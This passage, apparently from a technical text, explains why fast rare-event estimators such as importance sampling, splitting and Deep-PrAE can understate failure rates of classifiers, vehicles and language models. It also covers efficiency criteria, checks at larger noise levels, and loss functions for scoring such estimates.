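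## Whether an estimate of a rare failure can be trusted

A failure rate or a certified radius is only as reliable as the estimate of p used to calculate it. The confidence limits from direct sampling hold for a failure region of any shape, but the faster methods have no such guarantee. If one of them misses part of the failure region, its estimate can be too low even though its calculated error is small, and running it again will usually give the same answer.

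### A low estimate with a small error

Suppose a model fails when the noise along one direction rises above 3 standard deviations or falls below −3.2. The first region has a probability of 0.00135 and the second 0.00069, so p is 0.00204. A tester whose search found only the first region centers importance sampling at 3 and draws 10,000 samples. A typical result is:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
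| True failure rate | 0.00204 |
| Estimate | 0.00135 |
| 95% confidence interval calculated from the samples | 0.00130 to 0.00140 |
| Relative error calculated from the samples | 1.8% |
| Actual relative error of the method | about 29,000% |

The estimate misses a third of the failure rate, and the true value lies 28 standard errors above it. The estimate is correct on average only because of samples the tester never sees, as in the earlier example with boundaries on opposite sides. About one sample in 3.5 billion lands in the second region, with a weight of about 2.4 million. The calculated standard error comes from the same 10,000 samples as the estimate, so it leaves out the second region too. Repeating the run 100 times wouldn't help, because the chance that any of the million samples lands there is about one in 3,500.

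Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that the problem persists as failures become rarer. If both boundaries move outward in proportion, the estimate approaches the probability of the first region alone, and its calculated error remains modest, unless the number of samples grows exponentially.

Methods that adapt to their own results can make the same mistake. In a two-dimensional test, Arief and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two Gaussians, but a tester has to know that two are needed. In a five-dimensional test where the system failed everywhere outside a ball, the estimates were too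 low even with 75 Gaussians.

Repeated estimates for language models can also agree closely and still be wrong. Parulekar and Liu ran activation-space splitting and Quadratic Logit Decomposition five times each on 264 target tokens. For splitting, runs on the same token typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less, while the errors varied from token to token by factors of about 5 to more than 1,000. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors.

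### Upper bounds from a learned failure region

One response is to compute an upper bound on p instead of estimating p itself. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews methods that replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation. Many converge to the right answer with unlimited samples, but Bousquet considers this weak support for certifying a critical system, because nobody can tell when a sample is large enough. A useful upper bound would hold at the sample size the tester can run and be less than ten times p.

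Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, or Deep-PrAE, produces such a bound for systems whose failures satisfy a condition called orthogonal monotonicity. If one disturbance causes a failure, then any disturbance at least as extreme in every variable must cause one too. The method works as follows:

1. Run the system on disturbances from any rare-event method, and label each one pass or fail.
2. Mark as safe every disturbance that is no more extreme, in every variable, than one that passed. Monotonicity guarantees that these also pass.
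3. Train a small ReLU network to separate passes from failures, then adjust its threshold until everything it predicts to be safe lies inside the region from step 2.
4. Find the dominating points of the region where the network predicts failure, and estimate that region's probability by importance sampling.

The predicted failure region contains the real one, so the probability of the predicted region is an upper bound on p. The network's errors loosen this bound but don't invalidate it. A similar procedure that starts from the failing samples gives a lower bound.

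The safe region from step 2 is a union of boxes with a jagged edge, and each corner can add another dominating point. The network smooths this edge. In the two-dimensional test, the boxes produced 64 dominating points and the network produced two. The bound from the boxes was up to 100 times looser than the network's.

Arief and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car for 60 seconds, where a failure is a collision. The lead car changes its throttle at random every four seconds, which gives 15 random variables. With 10,000 runs, direct sampling produced no collisions at any setting. For the setting with the weakest brakes, the network produced 42 dominating points and the boxes produced 5,644. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the collision rate is below 10^(−8) would take about 400 seconds with Deep-PrAE and 3.7 months with direct sampling.

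The true collision rate is unknown, so this test cannot confirm that the bounds contain it. Splitting and the single-Gaussian cross-entropy method gave lower estimates than two methods with better coverage of the failure region, which suggests that the first two missed some collisions. The evidence for monotonicity is also partial. Arief and colleagues plotted collisions for pairs of the first five variables while holding the others fixed, and the collision region looked monotone in every plot.

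Monotonicity is plausible for a lead car that brakes harder and harder, but much less so for pixel noise, where a larger change can turn a wrong answer back into a right one. The guarantee also weakens quickly with dimension. In the flat-boundary example, if every variable contributes equally to the score, one passing sample can prove safety for at most 2.4% of the noise with 15 variables. With 784 variables, the fraction is at most about 10^(−208), so the guaranteed upper bound stays close to 1 for any feasible number of samples.

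Testers can still use a learned failure region to choose where to sample. Arief, Cen and colleagues do this with their Deep IS method in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*. Because they run the real system on every sample instead of relying on the network's prediction, they get an estimate of p rather than a bound. They tested a traffic-sign classifier on 32-by-32-pixel images with Gaussian noise.

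| Noise standard deviation | Direct samples for 10% relative error | Deep IS samples for 10% relative error | Deep IS estimate ÷ direct estimate | Deep-PrAE bound ÷ direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90,000 | 44,000 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 18 million | 419,000 | 1.02 | 14.3 |

The Deep-PrAE bounds exceeded the direct estimates, but by more than Bousquet's preferred factor of ten. Deep IS was much closer, but its estimate can be too low if the learned region omits some failures. The 9% shortfall at the higher noise level could come from such an omission or from chance. Finding the first 100 dominating points took 72 hours, and many more remained.

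### Whether a missed region matters

The usual standard, asymptotic efficiency, requires the squared relative error of a single sample to grow more slowly than any positive power of 1/p as the failure probability p shrinks. Direct sampling doesn't meet this standard because its squared relative error grows like 1/p. Importance sampling meets it if its sampling distribution has a center at every dominating point. It can fail if even one is missing, although missing a region is sometimes harmless.

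Bai and colleagues argue that this standard is too strict. It relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to limit the chance of a large error:

P(the estimate is off by more than δp) ≤ (squared relative error of one sample)/(Nδ²)

The inequality is valid but can be extremely loose. If the second boundary in the example moves from −3.2 to −6 and the importance sampling stays centered at 3, the second region accounts for less than one millionth of the failure rate. Missing that region barely changes the estimate, and 340 samples give a 10% error in practice. But the squared relative error of one sample is about 6 million, so a tester who relied on the variance would conclude that the same accuracy requires 600 million samples.

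The variance is enormous whether the second region lies at −3.2 or at −6, but missing that region matters only in the first case. The variance therefore can't be used to tell whether an omission is serious.

Bai and colleagues propose a standard called probabilistic efficiency, which directly limits the chance of a large relative error at a realistic sample size. They prove that, under standard conditions, centers at the nearest dominating points are enough to meet it. The proof concerns the limit of very small noise, in which the nearest regions account for almost all failures. At a given noise level, the omitted regions can still account for a large share of failures. With boundaries at 3 and −3.2 standard deviations, the second region accounts for 34% of failures. Halving the noise moves the boundaries to 6 and −6.4 and reduces that share to 7%.

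One test estimated the chance that a ten-step random walk would cross a threshold, a problem with ten dominating points. With 10,000 samples, centering the samples on only the nearest point gave 9.15 × 10^(−8), with a 95% margin of 0.52 × 10^(−8). Using all ten points gave 9.23 × 10^(−8), with a margin of 1.12 × 10^(−8). The estimates agree, but the nine extra points more than doubled the margin because they drew samples away from the region that mattered most.

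Their MNIST experiment is closer to testing a real network. They searched for dominating points around one image, found 100 in a week, and stopped without knowing how many remained. They then compared estimates that used from 1 to 41 of the points, with 100,000 samples per estimate. The number of points made no noticeable difference. The estimates also matched direct sampling at the noise levels where ten million direct samples gave a usable answer.

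Bai and colleagues recommend their standard as a complement to the older one when finding all the dominating points is impractical. They consider the older standard safer when a tester can find them all.

### Checks at larger noise levels

Comparing the estimate with direct sampling under extra noise is useful because the noise makes failures common and distant regions responsible for a larger share of them. When the noise is doubled, the boundaries at 3 and −3.2 are only 1.5 and 1.6 standard deviations away. The failure rate rises to 0.122, and the second region accounts for 45% of it. A thousand direct samples are enough to measure this rate to within about 9%.

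The mistake of centering importance sampling on the first region can now be detected. In a run of 1,000 samples, about one lands in the second region on average, and each such sample adds about 0.06 to the estimate. Some runs therefore return about 0.07 and others 0.12 or more. The tester can also detect the mistake by checking where the failures from direct sampling lie, since nearly half of them are on the side that the search missed.

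An estimate can agree with direct sampling at a larger noise level and still be wrong at the real one, because the extra noise makes a small failure region close to the input less important. Suppose a model fails above 5 standard deviations and also in a narrow strip between −4 and −3.99. With the noise doubled, the strip accounts for only 4% of failures, so a tester who missed it would still find good agreement with direct sampling. At the real noise level, the strip accounts for 83% of failures, and the estimate is almost six times too low.

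The MNIST experiment is partly protected against this error because its search finds the nearest remaining failure at each step. Any dominating point it has not reached must therefore be farther away than those it has found. Distant regions matter most at the larger noise levels, where comparison with direct sampling was possible. An adversarial attack does not guarantee that the dominating points it misses are farther away than those it finds.

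### How to score estimates when the truth is known

Researchers compare estimators on problems where direct sampling has already measured p. For rare failures, the score should depend on the ratio between the estimate p̂ and the true rate. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss for their language-model benchmark:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is zero when the estimate is right. If the estimate is ten times too low, p/p̂ is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1, or about 6.7. If the estimate is ten times too high, p/p̂ is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1, or about 1.4. The difference grows with the size of the error. A thousandfold underestimate gives a loss of about 992, compared with about 5.9 for a thousandfold overestimate.

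The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a tester minimizes their expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about p. Suppose a tester thinks p is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million. The mean is about one in 20,000, which is the chance that the next run fails, given those beliefs. With squared error on a logarithmic scale, the tester would instead minimize their expected loss by reporting one in 100,000.

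Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. According to Parulekar and Liu, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. The constant b turns a zero into a positive number. Because the adjustment depends on knowing true probabilities, the adjusted scores may overstate how well a method would do in practice.

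The Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which Parulekar and Liu introduced in 2026, stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment of the estimates. For one event, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same whether p is 10^(−5) or 10^(−9). The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss exactly. With ε = 0, tenfold errors cost:

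| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods neutrally and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks.

A finite penalty for an estimate of zero still depends on ε. At the setting they used with α = 2, the penalty is about 3,000 when the true rate is one in a billion and about 30 million when it is one in 100,000. A larger ε would reduce both. Varying ε over four orders of magnitude greatly changed the scores of the importance-sampling methods, but the comparison between splitting and Quadratic Logit Decomposition was mostly stable.

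### Why the best method depends on the penalty

On the language-model benchmark, the ranking of splitting and Quadratic Logit Decomposition depended on the loss used to score their estimates. Under the Shifted-Power Bregman loss with α = 1.5, splitting had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. With α = 2, it had the lower loss in none of them, even though the estimates were the same.

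As a simplified example, suppose method A's estimates are always 100 times too high, while method B's are ten times too high for half the events and ten times too low for the other half. B is closer to the truth every time, and with α = 1.5 its average loss is 3.0, compared with 16.2 for A. With α = 2, A's loss is 3.6 and B's is 4.0, so the less accurate method gets the better score because it never underestimates.

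But a tester who worries about underestimates can still use B and multiply its estimates by a safety factor. A factor of five reduces B's average loss at α = 2 to 1.6, well below A's. The reversal on the benchmark is therefore not a strong reason to prefer a method that happens to overestimate. Choosing the factor is difficult because it requires knowing how large B's errors are. A tester could measure them on more common failures, but they may be larger for rare ones.

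### What a confidence interval covers

An estimate of a failure rate can be wrong because of chance in the samples, because the method relies on a false assumption about failures missing from the samples, or because the perturbation distribution does not match the noise the system encounters in use. The table shows how large each error can be when the boundaries are at 3 and −3.2 standard deviations.

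| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Covered by an interval from direct sampling? | Covered by an interval from importance sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, with 10,000 samples centered at 3 | Typically off by 2% | Yes | Yes, for the regions sampled |
| Second region missed | 34% too low | Yes | No |
| Real noise 10% stronger than assumed | 59% too low, even with both regions included | No | No |

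An interval from direct sampling accounts for unseen failure regions because every failure has its correct chance of appearing in the sample. An interval from importance sampling is equally trustworthy only if the tester can show that no region is missing, for example by bounding the weights over the whole failure region. When splitting is used inside a language model, an interval calculated from repeated runs doesn't account for errors caused by slow-moving samples or by a density that fits the activations poorly. Deep-PrAE accounts for unseen regions if monotonicity holds.

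A tester can use a modest number of direct samples to limit how much a faster method may have missed. If importance sampling estimates a failure rate of one in a million and 100,000 direct runs produce no failures, the Clopper–Pearson limit on the whole failure rate is 3 in 100,000. The failures that importance sampling missed could therefore have a total probability up to 29 times its estimate. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million direct runs without a failure, so a claim that relies only on the direct samples needs as many of them as it would if the tester had never used importance sampling.

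A confidence interval calculated from the samples doesn't account for error from choosing the wrong noise. Non-parametric probabilistic robustness can show how sensitive the failure probability p is to that choice, and the sensitivity grows as failures become rarer. For one flat failure boundary at 3 standard deviations, a 1% error in the assumed noise level changes p by about 10%. At 6 standard deviations, a 0.3% error changes p by about as much, and noise 10% stronger than assumed makes failures 25 times as common.
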